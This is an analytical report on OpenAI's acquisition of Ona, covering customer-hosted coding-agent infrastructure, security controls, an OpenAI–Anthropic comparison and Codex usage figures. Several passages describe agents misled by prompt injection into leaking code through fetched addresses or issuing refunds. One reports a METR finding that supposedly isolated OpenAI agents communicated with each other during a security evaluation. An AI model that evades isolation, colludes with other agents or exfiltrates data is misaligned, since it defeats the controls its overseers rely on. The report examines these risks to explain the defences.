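Most of the other explanations are compatible with Clubic's. The trust explanation adds a step that Clubic's argument needs, which is that OpenAI was behind with large companies partly because it could not run agents where those companies wanted them, and Ona was meant to fix that. A better offer for large companies would also appeal to investors. OpenAI would want customers to stay whether it was behind or ahead, so the lock-in argument neither supports nor undermines Clubic's.

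Gartner, Andersen and Clubic disagree mainly about which rival mattered and what "too late" would mean. Gartner saw Anthropic as the rival and the gap as one feature, which OpenAI could close by shipping its own version. Andersen focused on Microsoft, while Clubic focused on Claude's lead in use and reputation, which a single purchase could hardly remove.

The companies' statements support the trust explanation most clearly, and Simo's remarks in March support the view that OpenAI felt it was losing developers and business customers. OpenAI did not mention Anthropic in its announcement, but this is not evidence against Clubic, because companies seldom name the rival they are trying to catch. The lock-in explanation depends more on what OpenAI does with Ona than on what it said in June. The critics would have a much stronger case if OpenAI stopped Ona's customers from running Claude Code in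 their environments or kept the best features for Codex.

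## How does Ona let an agent work for days inside a company's own cloud?

With Ona, the agent, the code and the tests run on rented machines in the customer's own account with a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS). Ona operates a service that starts and stops those machines. The user's laptop only displays the work, so closing it doesn't interrupt anything. OpenAI calls this customer-controlled execution, and provides the model and the orchestration.

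### From a file to a running machine

A new server has none of the project's tools, so Ona keeps a description of the workspace next to the code, in a file called `devcontainer.json`. Ona's sample file, about 15 lines long, specifies version 20 of Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, and Docker, which runs programs in containers (packages that hold a program and everything it needs). It also adds two extensions to the code editor and ends with a command that downloads the project's libraries.

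A second file lists the jobs to run at startup, such as filling a test database, and the services that have to keep running, such as the database itself. Both files are in the repository, which holds the project's code and its history, so setup changes can go through the same review as code changes.

Agents need these files more than people do. A programmer who finds the test database missing will ask a colleague, but an agent may spend an hour trying to install one or skip the tests that need it. Ona warns that its automations cannot reliably build or test a project whose files leave out the necessary tools. Every run starts a fresh environment from those files, so an omission will affect every run.

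When someone starts an environment, Ona creates a virtual machine, which shares physical hardware with others but behaves like a separate computer. Ona then builds the container on that machine, copies in the code and runs the startup jobs, which can take minutes for a large project. A prebuild shortens the wait by doing the slow steps ahead of time and saving the result. Customers can also pay for a warm pool, a group of machines that already have the latest prebuild loaded. Ona's *Changelog* says environments start from such a pool in about ten seconds. The customer sets the pool's minimum and maximum size, and Ona replaces the machines daily to keep their software up to date. The faster start helps a person who is waiting but makes little difference to a job that lasts two days.

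### What runs in the customer's account

Ona calls the software in the customer's account a runner. It creates the machines, copies the code from the code-hosting site, delivers passwords and other secrets to each environment, and runs the agent, the builds and the tests. On AWS, the runner is a small service, and each environment gets its own virtual machine, rented through Amazon's EC2. Google's cloud has an equivalent. Ona estimates that setting up a runner takes 30 to 60 minutes, presumably not counting the weeks a bank would need to approve it.

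Ona hosts the other half, the management plane. According to Ona's *Architecture Overview*, it handles logins, the organisation's settings, the dashboard and the coordination of runners. Administrators use it to define what agents may do, and the runner enforces those rules where the agent is working.

The management plane sends instructions and rules to the runner, which sends reports back. For example, the runner tests its network connections at startup and every five minutes after that, and sends Ona the results. Source code and the credentials for the code-hosting site stay on the runner's side. The customer's firewall must allow traffic between the runner and the management plane, and Ona's *AWS access requirements* lists the necessary addresses. A customer that doesn't want this traffic on the public internet can use a private AWS connection.

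It is less clear where the agent's conversation is stored. That conversation includes whatever code the agent has read. Users can browse the conversation and the changed files even after the environment has stopped, so another system must be supplying them. A careful customer would ask where those copies are and who can read them.

Gitpod tried other arrangements before settling on this division, according to *Building CISO-approved agent fleet architecture*, a talk by Bichard, its field chief technology officer (CISO stands for chief information security officer). The company first hosted many customers together on Google's cloud. It then tried having large customers install the whole product themselves, which proved difficult, and ended up with a light runner in the customer's AWS account. Ona's *Architecture* describes an earlier version that already had one half in the customer's account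 and a control service in Gitpod's.

Codex was not part of that arrangement when OpenAI announced the deal. In July 2026, Ona's *Model access* still listed its Codex agent as available only on Ona Cloud, where Ona provided the machines. By November, Ona listed Codex for every runner, including those in customers' own accounts, which was the combination OpenAI had said in June it wanted. The November list of places to put a runner no longer included Ona Cloud, and both remaining options, AWS and Google's cloud, required an Enterprise plan. OpenAI may have been narrowing Ona to large customers, though documentation is weaker evidence of that than an announcement.

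### Keeping the work, then deleting it

On AWS, environments store their files on EBS volumes, which are virtual disks that can outlast the machine using them. When an environment stops, its files remain but its running programs end, so the database and other services must restart when someone reopens it.

An environment keeps running after the user closes their laptop, but an inactivity timeout can stop it. Ona's changelog describes the timeout as how long an environment keeps running after the user stops interacting with it, so a short setting could interrupt an overnight job. Users can choose an hour, three hours or no limit, within the maximum their organisation allows. Ona also automatically stops agent runs that have lost their runner or are no longer making progress.

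Ona's environments are persistent in that they survive a disconnection, but they aren't meant to be kept for years. By default, Ona archives an environment three days after it stops. Enterprise customers can change this to anywhere from one to 30 days. They can also choose whether archived environments are deleted after a set time, from one day to four weeks, or never. Deletion permanently erases any changes the agent hasn't pushed to the repository.

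Deletion is slower than Ona's marketing page *Security & Governance for the next era of software* suggests, which says an environment is "destroyed" when the task is done. With the default archive time and a four-week wait, a copy of the code could remain on disk for a month after the agent finished. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI acquires AI agent orchestration startup Ona* (2026) lists prompt deletion as one of Ona's advantages over a laptop, where old files tend to remain. That advantage depends on an administrator choosing a short period before deletion.

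### The controls on an agent

An agent left alone for two days may do something the company didn't want, either because it misunderstood the task or because a prompt injection misdirected it. Ona's controls limit what the agent can use and record what it did.

Credentials are the most developed of these. Traditionally, a program gets into a cloud account with a permanent key, which works for anyone who copies it until someone cancels it. With Ona, an environment instead requests a signed token that identifies the organisation, the project and the environment. It presents the token to AWS, which checks Ona's signature and the customer's own rules, then returns temporary credentials for a role the customer has defined. According to Ona, these expire after an hour by default, so a leaked credential soon stops working. The customer can also limit what a leaked credential opens by writing narrow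 rules. For example, a bank could let only the environments in its payments project read the payments test data, or only those that one particular developer created.

Network limits are meant to stop code and data from being sent anywhere the company has not approved. The company's own equipment does much of the enforcement. The machines are in the company's private network, so its firewall controls which addresses they can reach, and the company can send all traffic through a proxy that inspects it. Ona also documents how to run without public internet access, using private connections to the AWS services the runner needs.

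Ona also controls incoming traffic. If an agent changes a website and starts a test copy for someone to look at, that person reaches it through a port, a numbered connection point on the machine. Ona requires visitors to log in to use a shared port, and an administrator can restrict sharing to the organisation or to the person who created the environment.

Ona's marketing page advertises protected file paths, which are meant to keep an agent out of certain folders, such as one that holds encryption keys, even if something tricks it into looking there. The page also advertises rules for which outside servers an agent can contact, and SiliconANGLE repeated both claims when it reported the deal. But in August, the public policy format in Ona's *Create Security Policy* only had settings for who may open a shared port and which programs may run. Ona's *Veto* describes a tool for detecting confidential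 data on its way out of the network, but marks it as planned. Ona may have given some customers controls that the public format lacks. Without those controls, a bank would have to rely on its own firewall for outbound traffic, and the surest way to protect an encryption key would be to keep it off the machine.

Ona identifies blocked programs by their content. It uses SHA-256, a standard cryptographic hash, to turn a program's file into a short fingerprint that is the same for every identical copy. It then compares the fingerprint of each program about to start with those of the blocked programs. If a bank blocked curl, a common program for transferring data over the internet, Ona would also block a copy that a build script had saved under another name. The comparison takes place in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so it covers every program in the environment as well as the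 commands the agent types. A simpler list of forbidden commands applies only to the agent.

Ona advises administrators to start with a rule that only logs each use of a program, then switch to blocking after reviewing the results. This is sensible because many ordinary scripts depend on the same few programs. Blocking bash, which runs a large share of them, can make an environment unusable.

Ona's audit log lets the company find out afterwards who did what. Each entry records the time, the action, its target, and the person, service or runner responsible. Administrators can export the entries to the company's security monitoring, but ordinary members cannot read the log, even for environments they own. Ona leaves out routine status messages. When it records a blocked program, it omits the full command, because people sometimes type passwords into commands. For example, the log can show that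 an agent's environment tried to run curl at 3:12 a.m., but the agent's reason, if it gave one, would be in the conversation.

Ona suggests that customers connect their company's login system first, then set a few organisation-wide limits, and block commands and programs where there is a definite risk.

### Updating one library in 400 repositories

A hypothetical bank uses the same outdated library in 400 repositories. The new version fixes a security hole but renames a function, so each program needs slightly different edits. Ona's *Documentation* includes repairing failed library updates and making organisation-wide changes among its examples, so the job is typical. Real banks buy this product, and Ona displays BNY's logo on its website.

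On Monday at nine, an engineer sets up an automation in the dashboard. She selects the 400 projects and writes instructions to update the library, run the tests, fix whatever the update breaks and open a pull request. A pull request is a proposed change that other people can review before it becomes part of the code. The management plane passes the job to the runner in the bank's AWS account.

Ona allows up to 1,000 projects in an automation and runs up to 25 actions at a time, with the rest waiting in a queue. The bank's administrators have set a lower limit of 10 to avoid overloading its test systems. If each repository takes 70 minutes on average, mostly waiting for tests, all 400 repositories take 400 × 70 / 10 = 2,800 minutes, or about 47 hours. With 25 at a time, they would take less than 19 hours.

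For each repository, the runner starts a fresh machine, copies the code onto it and starts Codex. The agent loop then works the same way as on a laptop, except that the harness, files and tests are all on the bank's machine. When the tests pass, the agent opens a pull request, and the runner takes the next repository from the queue.

By six in the evening about 77 repositories are done, and the engineer closes her laptop. On the train home she checks the job on her phone. Landgraf promised access from "any laptop, phone, or tablet" and quoted a customer who starts security investigations by phone during meetings. She sees that nine repositories have failed, all because an internal program still relies on the function's old name. She opens one of the conversations, tells the agent how to handle the problem, and makes a note to rerun the other eight with the same instruction. Nothing runs on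 the phone, and the only bank code that needs to be on it is the lines she reads.

The job involves several secrets, and no single machine needs all of them.

| Secret | Where it is | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer's login | The bank's own login system | Opening the dashboard on her laptop or phone |
| Credentials for the code-hosting site | The runner, in the bank's AWS account | Copying the 400 repositories |
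| Test database password | The environment, which receives it from the runner at startup | Running the tests |
| Temporary AWS credentials | The environment, for an hour at a time | Using whatever the bank's role permits |
| Key for the model | The runner's settings, encrypted and not exposed inside environments | Paying for and reaching the model |
| Key that signs identity tokens | Ona | Proving which environment is making a request |

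The bank's AWS account accepts an environment's token because Ona signed it with a key the bank does not control. The bank therefore trusts Ona, and since August OpenAI, to protect that key and issue tokens correctly.

By about 7:40 on Wednesday morning, the queue is empty and the bank has close to 400 pull requests for people to accept or reject. At five minutes each, reading them all would take one person more than 33 hours, nearly as long as the agents took. If 60 teams own the repositories, each team has about half an hour of reading, which is manageable. But people are easily tempted to approve hundreds of nearly identical changes without looking, and the few that the agent got wrong will look much like the others.

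Ona does not itself require this review. Since the spring, its agent has been able to merge a pull request (add the change to the main code) when a user asks. A bank that wants a person to approve every change should therefore set that rule on its code-hosting site, where it applies to both agents and employees.

### What the customer still depends on

The bank keeps its repositories in its own cloud, but every prompt contains the parts of the code that the agent is working on. If the model runs on OpenAI's servers, OpenAI receives all of that code.

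Enterprise customers on AWS can send the agent's model requests to Amazon instead of OpenAI, by using their own key to connect Codex to Amazon Bedrock, a service that runs other companies' models. OpenAI confirms that such requests bypass its own hosted service when Codex runs on a local machine, and the same should be true in an Ona environment. A bank that already keeps its machines with Amazon thus avoids sending code to another company. However, AWS may by default process these requests in any of its supported regions around the world, and for OpenAI's newer models the only alternative that Ona documents is processing in the United States. A German bank that must keep its data in Europe could put the runner in Frankfurt and still have its code leave the continent whenever the agent called the model.

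To keep all the text in-house, a customer would have to run the model on its own hardware. In July, Ona named OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Google as the outside providers. Customers needed an exception to use any of them instead of the access Ona supplied.

The customer also pays for the machines. The library update takes about 467 machine-hours, which comes to $93 at an assumed 20 cents an hour. The model could easily cost more, since $1 of use per repository would add $400. Ona estimates that each private network connection costs about $7.20 a month in each AWS zone, before data fees. Ten connections in three zones would cost $216 a month, even if no agent was working. Administrators can give each user a monthly budget for AI use, but Ona does not block anyone who exceeds it. The limits on how many actions run at once and how long each may take are better protection against an agent that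 gets stuck and keeps retrying.

Isolation can fail. Separate machines keep one agent's mistakes away from another's files, but the agents may still share a code-hosting site, internal services and sometimes a test database. In August 2026 the independent evaluator METR reported that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated with one another during a security evaluation. Running agents in the customer's cloud does not remove this risk, but it shifts the exposure from the vendor to the customer, because an agent that escapes its limits in a bank's cloud account is already inside the bank's network.

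## How did the two companies' infrastructure for agents compare?

Like Ona, Anthropic and OpenAI both came to offer agents that work inside a customer's own cloud. Anthropic began offering a version on 19 May 2026, 23 days before OpenAI announced the Ona deal. OpenAI released its own on 10 September, about sixteen weeks after Anthropic. Ordinary Codex users complained that most of their work stopped when their laptop stopped running. OpenAI addressed this at the end of September, apparently without using Ona.

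### What Codex could do in the cloud before the deal

Codex already had cloud tasks, which developers could start from ChatGPT's website, the terminal, Slack or a GitHub comment. For each task, OpenAI created a container on its own servers, copied in the repository and let the agent work there alone. According to Daniel Vaughan's March guide, *Codex Cloud vs Codex Local* (2026), a run took one to 30 minutes. The developer normally had no connection to the task during that time and received a list of changed lines at the end.

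That is long enough for the double discount but not for moving the whole shop to a new database, which takes six hours. Daniel Vaughan's range may describe typical runs rather than a hard limit, but his *Codex Cloud Environments* (2026) confirmed on 31 May that the containers were temporary. OpenAI could cache a prepared container so that the next task started faster, but this did not preserve an agent's unfinished work for someone to inspect the next day.

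The security settings were strict, with internet access off by default while the agent worked. Users could allow particular domains, and OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a further setting that permits requests for information and blocks those that send or change it. This makes it harder for a misled agent to upload a company's code, though an agent can still hide data in the address of a page it fetches. According to The Forge's June guide, *Codex Cloud, GitHub & CI Automation*, OpenAI gave passwords only to the setup script, which might need one to download a private library, and removed them before the agent started. This prevented the agent from leaking the password to the shop's test database, but also from using it to log in.

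At the time of the deal, most Codex work ran on people's own laptops and PCs, sometimes for hours, according to Neowin's *OpenAI is making Codex more useful in Chrome and the cloud*. Customers who used Codex with an API key, and so paid by the token instead of by subscription, got no cloud features, according to the early June version of OpenAI's *Codex manual*.

Determined developers could work around this. OpenAI's *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026) describes an update, released on 16 April, that let the Codex app connect to a remote machine over SSH, a standard way of controlling one computer from another. A developer could rent a server, install Codex and leave it running. Sigal's *Run Codex in the cloud* (2026) lists the chores involved, such as creating the server, configuring the SSH keys and installing the project's dependencies. Sigal was advertising a ready-made alternative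 that the hosting company DigitalOcean began selling two weeks after OpenAI announced the Ona deal.

One developer can look after one such server, but a bank with 400 repositories needs orchestration software, which OpenAI did not yet sell for Codex. OpenAI had a platform for company agents, Frontier, but presented it separately from Codex.

### What Anthropic had by then

Claude Code also had cloud sessions. A developer could agree on a plan with Claude in the terminal, type one command to have Claude carry it out on Anthropic's servers, and start other sessions in parallel. Another command listed the running sessions, and the developer could pull any of them back into the terminal, according to *Claude Code on the web*, Anthropic's documentation as of early June.

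Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* still labels Claude Code's cloud sessions a research preview in the version from 28 July. By that date, users could also start sessions from the mobile app or schedule them with routines. Remote Control connected a phone or browser to a session on the user's own computer, which had to stay awake, so the feature didn't work once a developer had packed up the laptop.

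For companies, the more important product was Claude Managed Agents, a set of APIs (interfaces through which one program uses another) for building agents that run on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic supplies the harness and manages state, memory, permissions and schedules, according to Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents*. A bank could use it to build an agent that checks loan applications, for example, without writing its own agent loop.

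The May release that Gartner later pointed to added self-hosted sandboxes to this service. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's blog, reported that Anthropic launched them at a developer event in London. The agent loop stays on Anthropic's servers, but the tools run on the customer's machines. A small program there, called a worker, collects each command the model issues, runs it and returns the output. The worker needs only outbound web connections, according to Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes*, so the customer does not have to open its firewall to incoming traffic. Anthropic also tells customers to keep their main API key off the worker's machine, because the agent's commands could read it.

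Customers could supply the machines themselves or rent them from Cloudflare, Daytona, Modal or Vercel, according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*. The same release introduced MCP tunnels, encrypted connections through which an agent can reach a company's internal databases and services. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting models to outside tools.)

Both features were new and incomplete. The sandboxes were in public beta, and companies had to apply for access to the tunnels. The Decoder's *Anthropic adds self-hosted sandboxes and MCP tunnels to Claude Managed Agents* noted that Anthropic was not handing over full control of the agent. A week after the launch, Digital Applied reported that agents in self-hosted sandboxes could not retain memory between sessions, and that companies that bought Claude through Anthropic's platform on AWS could not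 use the sandboxes.

### Did Anthropic already sell what Ona sold?

Anthropic's Managed Agents offered part of what Ona did. With either product, a bank could keep the machines and their files in its own cloud while the vendor handled the orchestration. But Managed Agents was a kit for software developers, whereas Ona was a finished product for managing programming work. To update a library in 400 repositories with Managed Agents, the bank would have had to write a program to start 400 sessions, supply each with a machine that had the right tools, and collect the results. Ona had a dashboard for this, along with prebuilt workspaces and an audit log.

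Anthropic also did not yet have a publicly available way for companies to run Claude Code's cloud sessions on their own machines. The closest substitute in early June was probably Ona, whose environments could run Claude Code. OpenAI was therefore buying a company that had been filling this gap for Anthropic's customers.

This makes Gartner's explanation of the deal only partly convincing. The dates fit, and both products addressed the same concern about where an agent runs. But a bank that wanted to run its programmers' agents in its own cloud, without building much itself, could not yet get that directly from either OpenAI or Anthropic.

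### What had changed by the time the deal closed

By 12 August, two days after OpenAI's acquisition of Ona closed, Anthropic had filled the gap in Claude Code with self-hosted environments, which were in public beta. The Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod tried one on a server rented from Amazon (*Claude Code Self-Hosted Environment Feature Arrives*, 2026). Some organisations had already used the feature in a preview programme, according to Anthropic's *Run Claude Code sessions on your own compute*. It is unclear from the public record whether Anthropic was already working on the feature before the Ona deal or sped up its work because of the deal.

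The customer runs a program that Anthropic, like Ona, calls a runner. A session can start from a browser, the phone or desktop app, or a routine. The runner then copies the repository, starts Claude Code and cleans up afterwards, according to Anthropic's *Self-hosted environments configuration*. In this setup the harness runs in the customer's network, whereas in Managed Agents it runs on Anthropic's infrastructure and sends out individual commands.

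According to Anthropic's *Self-hosted environments*, the copied code and anything built from it stay on the customer's machines, but the session's content still goes to Anthropic. Ona's design involves the same compromise.

Anthropic did not push the option very hard. It "strongly" recommended its own servers to most enterprises and told the others to assign engineers to set up and maintain their environments. According to the August version of *Self-hosted environments*, the feature was limited to Team and Enterprise plans and was off by default. A bank that can afford a platform team may not mind the maintenance, but for a company of 40 programmers it could easily cost more than the control is worth.

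OpenAI's main change over the summer was the July merger of Codex into the ChatGPT desktop app. Sottiaux said in a podcast interview, reported in 龙's *Codex主管Tibo* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that ChatGPT ran entirely in the cloud and Codex entirely on the user's machine. He was presumably leaving out Codex's cloud tasks, which suggests they were a small part of the product. For the merger, OpenAI had to move the agent to the cloud cheaply enough to include it in the $20-a-month Plus plan.

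ChatGPT Work, the agent for office tasks, ran the complete Codex harness with a virtual machine in the cloud. Sottiaux said users had found they could install the 3D modelling program Blender on the machine. He wanted people to be able to do anything in ChatGPT that they could do in Codex, and vice versa. OpenAI was evidently building cloud machines for agents on its own while its purchase of Ona awaited approval.

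### What OpenAI released in September

On 10 September, a month after the closing, OpenAI released its Agents API in public beta. OpenAI runs the Codex harness, and the developer chooses where the tools run. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) lists three options: OpenAI's own sandbox, the customer's infrastructure, or a machine from one of nine partners. The nine include all four of Anthropic's partners from May. Developers pay only for the tokens and tools their agents use.

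This is OpenAI's answer to Managed Agents, and both the division of work and the security advice are almost identical. A machine that runs the tools gets a key that can only connect it to the service. OpenAI warns that code written by the agent can read this key, and recommends keeping the passwords for other services outside the machine, with a go-between that adds them to approved requests.

The larger change for Codex users came on 29 September at DevDay, OpenAI's annual developer conference. They could start a task in the cloud, then follow and redirect it from a phone or another computer. Agents would keep working after users closed their laptops, according to the announcement on OpenAI's developer forum, *Meet the all new Codex Cloud* (VeitB, 2026).

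The "finally" was fair, because people clearly wanted more than the preview of Codex that had been available in ChatGPT's mobile app since May. A forum thread about controlling the command-line version from a phone had nearly 51,000 views by October.

In the new version, the user first creates a reusable environment. CodeReport Global's *OpenAI Codex Cloud* (2026), a guide based on OpenAI's documentation, describes how Codex inspects the project, works out which tools and versions it needs, installs them and tests the result. The user reviews and publishes this setup. Every new task starts from its own copy of the published files.

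The task also keeps its own files from then on, including uncommitted changes (those not yet saved to the repository's history) and any tools the agent has installed. Suppose a developer starts the shop's database migration on Monday and publishes an environment with newer tools on Tuesday. New tasks get the newer tools, while the migration continues with its existing files. OpenAI still advises people to commit anything important.

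At DevDay, OpenAI also announced Bedrock Managed Agents, which it launched with AWS, and a security service that continuously scans repositories in the cloud (赛博禅心, 2026, *OpenAI年度发布会实录*). It also introduced Dots, personal agents inside ChatGPT that keep their context and continue working over time (Shipper, 2026, *Vibe Check*). By then OpenAI was selling agents that keep running after a session ends, and it sold them to programmers, office workers and companies building their own software.

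On his way to DevDay, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison tried to build a small tool from his phone with Codex Cloud, ran into problems, and switched to Claude Code on the web. He recorded this in *OpenAI DevDay 2026 live blog* (Willison, 2026) before the keynote began. This is one person's experience on one morning, and he was probably using the old version, so it is slightly better evidence of why OpenAI replaced Codex Cloud than of how the replacement performs.

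### The two services side by side

The table below shows the latest arrangements documented by early December, with the dates of the main changes.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Where the agent runs | Codex: the user's computer or OpenAI's servers; by November also the customer's AWS or Google account, through Ona. Agents API: tools can run on the customer's machines (beta, 10 September) | Claude Code: the user's computer or Anthropic's servers; by 12 August also the customer's machines (beta). Managed Agents: tools can run on the customer's machines (beta, 19 May) |
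| Who runs the orchestration | OpenAI, including Ona's service since 10 August | Anthropic, including for self-hosted environments |
| How long state lasts | In June, a cloud task had a temporary container. Since 29 September each task keeps its files | By November, an idle session's machine paused with its files saved, but Anthropic could later reclaim it |
| Limits on credentials | In June, OpenAI removed secrets before the agent started. By October, a proxy could add them to requests | By November, a proxy added secrets to requests on Anthropic's servers. Self-hosted environments lack this |
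| Limits on network access | Internet off by default in March. By October, presets and lists of allowed domains | By November, package sites and other approved domains by default. Self-hosted sessions use the customer's network rules |
| What the service logs | By November, Codex could export activity records. Ona has a separate audit log | By November, Claude Code could export activity records |
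| How a person can intervene | In March, mostly by reviewing the finished changes. Since 29 September, by redirecting a task from a phone or another computer | In June, from the web or by moving a session to the terminal. By 28 July, also from the mobile app |

In early June, the tools differed most clearly in where they could run and whether someone could step in before a task finished. By December the two columns are similar, and each company offers two arrangements for cautious customers. The vendor either runs the harness itself and sends commands to the customer's machine, or lets the harness run on the customer's machine as well.

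The two companies also settled on the same way to protect credentials. When the shop's agent looks up an order with a payment company, for example, it sends the request without the real key. A proxy outside the agent's machine checks the destination, adds the key and forwards the request. The agent never sees the key, so it cannot leak it. A prompt injection could still make the agent refund every order, because the proxy checks where a request is going but not whether it should be made.

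This method does not cover every secret or every customer. Codex's version works only for encrypted web requests on the standard port, according to CodeReport Global. Most databases use other protocols, so the agent would have to receive a test database's password as an ordinary setting that it can read. Claude Code's version is not available for self-hosted environments or to companies that manage their own encryption keys, according to the 22 November version of Anthropic's *Cloud environments*. These customers, who are the most likely to want the protection, have to build their own.

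A Claude Code environment with network access set to "Limited" can also still reach GitHub, any host for which it has a stored secret, and any outside services the user has connected through Anthropic, because these connections bypass the list of allowed domains. Administrators can share an environment with a standard list, but they cannot force that list onto environments employees make for themselves. Anthropic blocks the agent from deleting branches (parallel versions of the code) on GitHub, but lets it push changes directly to any branch, rather than only propose them, unless the customer sets a rule on GitHub to prevent this.

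Neither company's hosted environment keeps unfinished work permanently. Claude Code's machine pauses after a few minutes without activity, and the next message resumes it with its files in place. If Anthropic has reclaimed the machine, the session gets a new one, and anything the agent had not pushed to the repository may be lost. Codex's saved tasks look more durable in theory, but people had been using them for only two months.

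Both companies' coding agents produce their own activity records in OpenTelemetry, a common format for sending such data to an organization's monitoring system. Ona's controls work partly from outside the agent, so they can catch things that the agent's own records might miss. These controls are the part of OpenAI's purchase that neither company's standard cloud service obviously duplicated.

### Has Ona's technology reached Codex?

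The one visible product link is the Codex agent that Ona now offers in customers' own AWS and Google accounts. Ona says customers have to connect it to an OpenAI model. This provides much of what OpenAI promised in June, but it puts Codex into Ona rather than Ona into Codex. It did not strictly require an acquisition, since Ona was already running the open-source harness on its own cloud before the deal closed.

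However, there is no public sign of Ona. OpenAI did not mention it when it launched the Agents API or the new Codex Cloud. Ona is not among the nine sandbox partners, although a subsidiary might not count as one. It is also missing from the Codex release notes for 27 October to 18 November collected in Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

Those notes do show OpenAI still working on the problem Ona was meant to help with. By 13 November, macOS and Linux users who opted in could send images to cloud conversations from the terminal, choose a model for those conversations and archive them. On 18 November, OpenAI improved automatic reconnection for dropped cloud conversations. In late October, it also added Google's cloud as a source of models for Codex, which already supported Amazon's. That changes who supplies the model, but the agent can still run on a laptop.

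Work on Codex by staff from Astral, the maker of Python tools that OpenAI agreed to buy in March, is easier to identify than work by Ona's. An account called "charliemarsh-oai", presumably that of Astral's founder Charlie Marsh, appears beside two fixes to Codex's connections in the 18 November release. Most of the other account names there are hard to connect to anyone, so some could well belong to Ona's engineers.

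OpenAI's silence is weak evidence that it has not used Ona's technology, because companies rarely say which acquired code is in a product. The dates are somewhat better evidence, since the acquisition closed on 10 August, 31 days before the Agents API and 50 before the new Codex Cloud. That left very little time to rebuild either service around another company's software. OpenAI also says its hosted sandbox for the Agents API uses the same infrastructure as Codex and ChatGPT. It most likely built both services itself, perhaps with some late help from Ona's staff.

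Companies that want to run coding agents on their own infrastructure have to deal with more products from OpenAI than from Anthropic. A programmer whose employer has set up Claude Code's self-hosted environments can start a session in the usual app and have it run inside the company's network. Neither of OpenAI's September announcements describes that option for an ordinary Codex task. The Codex Cloud that OpenAI showed at DevDay runs on OpenAI's servers. A bank that wants Codex in its own cloud can instead use Ona's dashboard or build something with the Agents API.

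## How many people used Codex and Claude Code?

OpenAI's count of weekly Codex users rose from roughly half a million at the start of 2026 to more than 35 million at the end of September, but in July OpenAI began including people who used ChatGPT Work, its office agent, so the two figures are not comparable. Early in the year, Anthropic reported how fast Claude Code's user base was growing but not how large it was. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which coding agent had more users.

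### OpenAI's published counts

The January figure is the least certain. Huxiu puts it at about 0.6 million. According to the blog post *OpenAI Reports 900M Weekly ChatGPT Users, 50M Subscribers, 9M Paying Business Users* (2026), OpenAI announced 1.6 million weekly users on 27 February and said the number had more than tripled since the start of the year, which would put January at about 0.53 million or less. Fortune (2026) also reported the 1.6 million figure on 4 March.

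The spring counts are firmer because OpenAI announced each of them. It reported more than 2 million users in March, when it agreed to buy Astral, according to a Reuters report cited in the encyclopedia article *OpenAI Codex (AI agent)*. Neowin's *OpenAI's Codex hits 4 million weekly active users* gives 3 million in early April and 4 million two weeks later. The last count of Codex alone, more than 5 million, comes from OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2 June 2026).

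OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work on 9 July and announced several user milestones over the following days, though secondary reports disagree about the dates. 董's *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*, published on Wallstreetcn on 15 July, dates the 6 million milestone to 12 July, 7 million to about 24 hours later, and 8 million to Sunday. These dates are inconsistent, because 12 July was a Sunday and the next Sunday came after the article was published.

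凤凰网's *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (roughly, "A million new users a day"; 2026) gives a more plausible date for the 8 million. It reports that OpenAI marked the milestone by resetting everyone's usage limits at 3 a.m. on 15 July, presumably Beijing time, when it was still 14 July in California. Sottiaux announced 9 million on 16 July and said his team had been too busy keeping the service stable to announce it sooner. The announcement dates are therefore only a rough guide to when the count passed each milestone.

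*OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (The Next Web, 2026) reported the 10 million figure, crediting Bloomberg. In August, Sottiaux confirmed 20 million, which matched internal data that CNBC had obtained, according to a later article, *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (虎嗅网, 2026). The latest public count is the 35 million that OpenAI announced at DevDay, as reported in *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (新浪网, 2026).

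| Date in 2026 | Weekly users | Products in the count | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the year | about 0.6 million | Codex | Huxiu |
| 27 February | 1.6 million | Codex | OpenAI, also in Fortune |
| 19 March | over 2 million | Codex | OpenAI, through Reuters |
| Early April | 3 million | Codex | OpenAI, through Neowin |
| Week of 20 April | 4 million | Codex | OpenAI, through Neowin |
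| 2 June | over 5 million | Codex | OpenAI |
| 12 July | 6 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work | Sottiaux, through 董 |
| About 13 July | 7 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work | Sottiaux, through 董 |
| 14 or 15 July | 8 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work | OpenAI, through 凤凰网 |
| By 16 July | 9 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work | Sottiaux, through 凤凰网 |
| 21 July | 10 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work | OpenAI, through The Next Web |
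| About 21 August | 20 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work | Sottiaux and CNBC, through 虎嗅网 |
| 29 September | over 35 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work | OpenAI, through 新浪网 |

Growth had slowed before the July launch. Codex went from 3 million to 4 million users in two weeks in April, but took about six weeks to reach 5 million. The 10 million users on 21 July were nearly double the number from earlier that month, according to 鲍 in *OpenAI智能体用户突破1000万，ChatGPT Work发布后需求翻倍*, so the count was probably not far above 5 million in early July. When OpenAI agreed to buy Ona in June, Codex had far more users than in January but was growing more slowly than in April.

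### Why the later counts do not measure developers

Some Codex users were not programmers even before July. OpenAI said in June that knowledge workers, such as analysts and marketers, made up about 20% of Codex's users and that this group was growing more than three times as fast as developers. That leaves at most about 4 million developers among the 5 million users.

Since July the two products have sat side by side in the ChatGPT desktop app. Both can read files, use tools and carry out long tasks, and they share one usage allowance. An accountant might open Codex to clean up a spreadsheet, while a programmer asks Work to summarise a bug report. Separate counts for the two products would still be only a rough guide to who was programming, and OpenAI's milestones did not separate them. (Sottiaux's August post mentioned only Codex, but CNBC's matching figure covered agents for both coding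 and work, so he was probably using the name loosely.)

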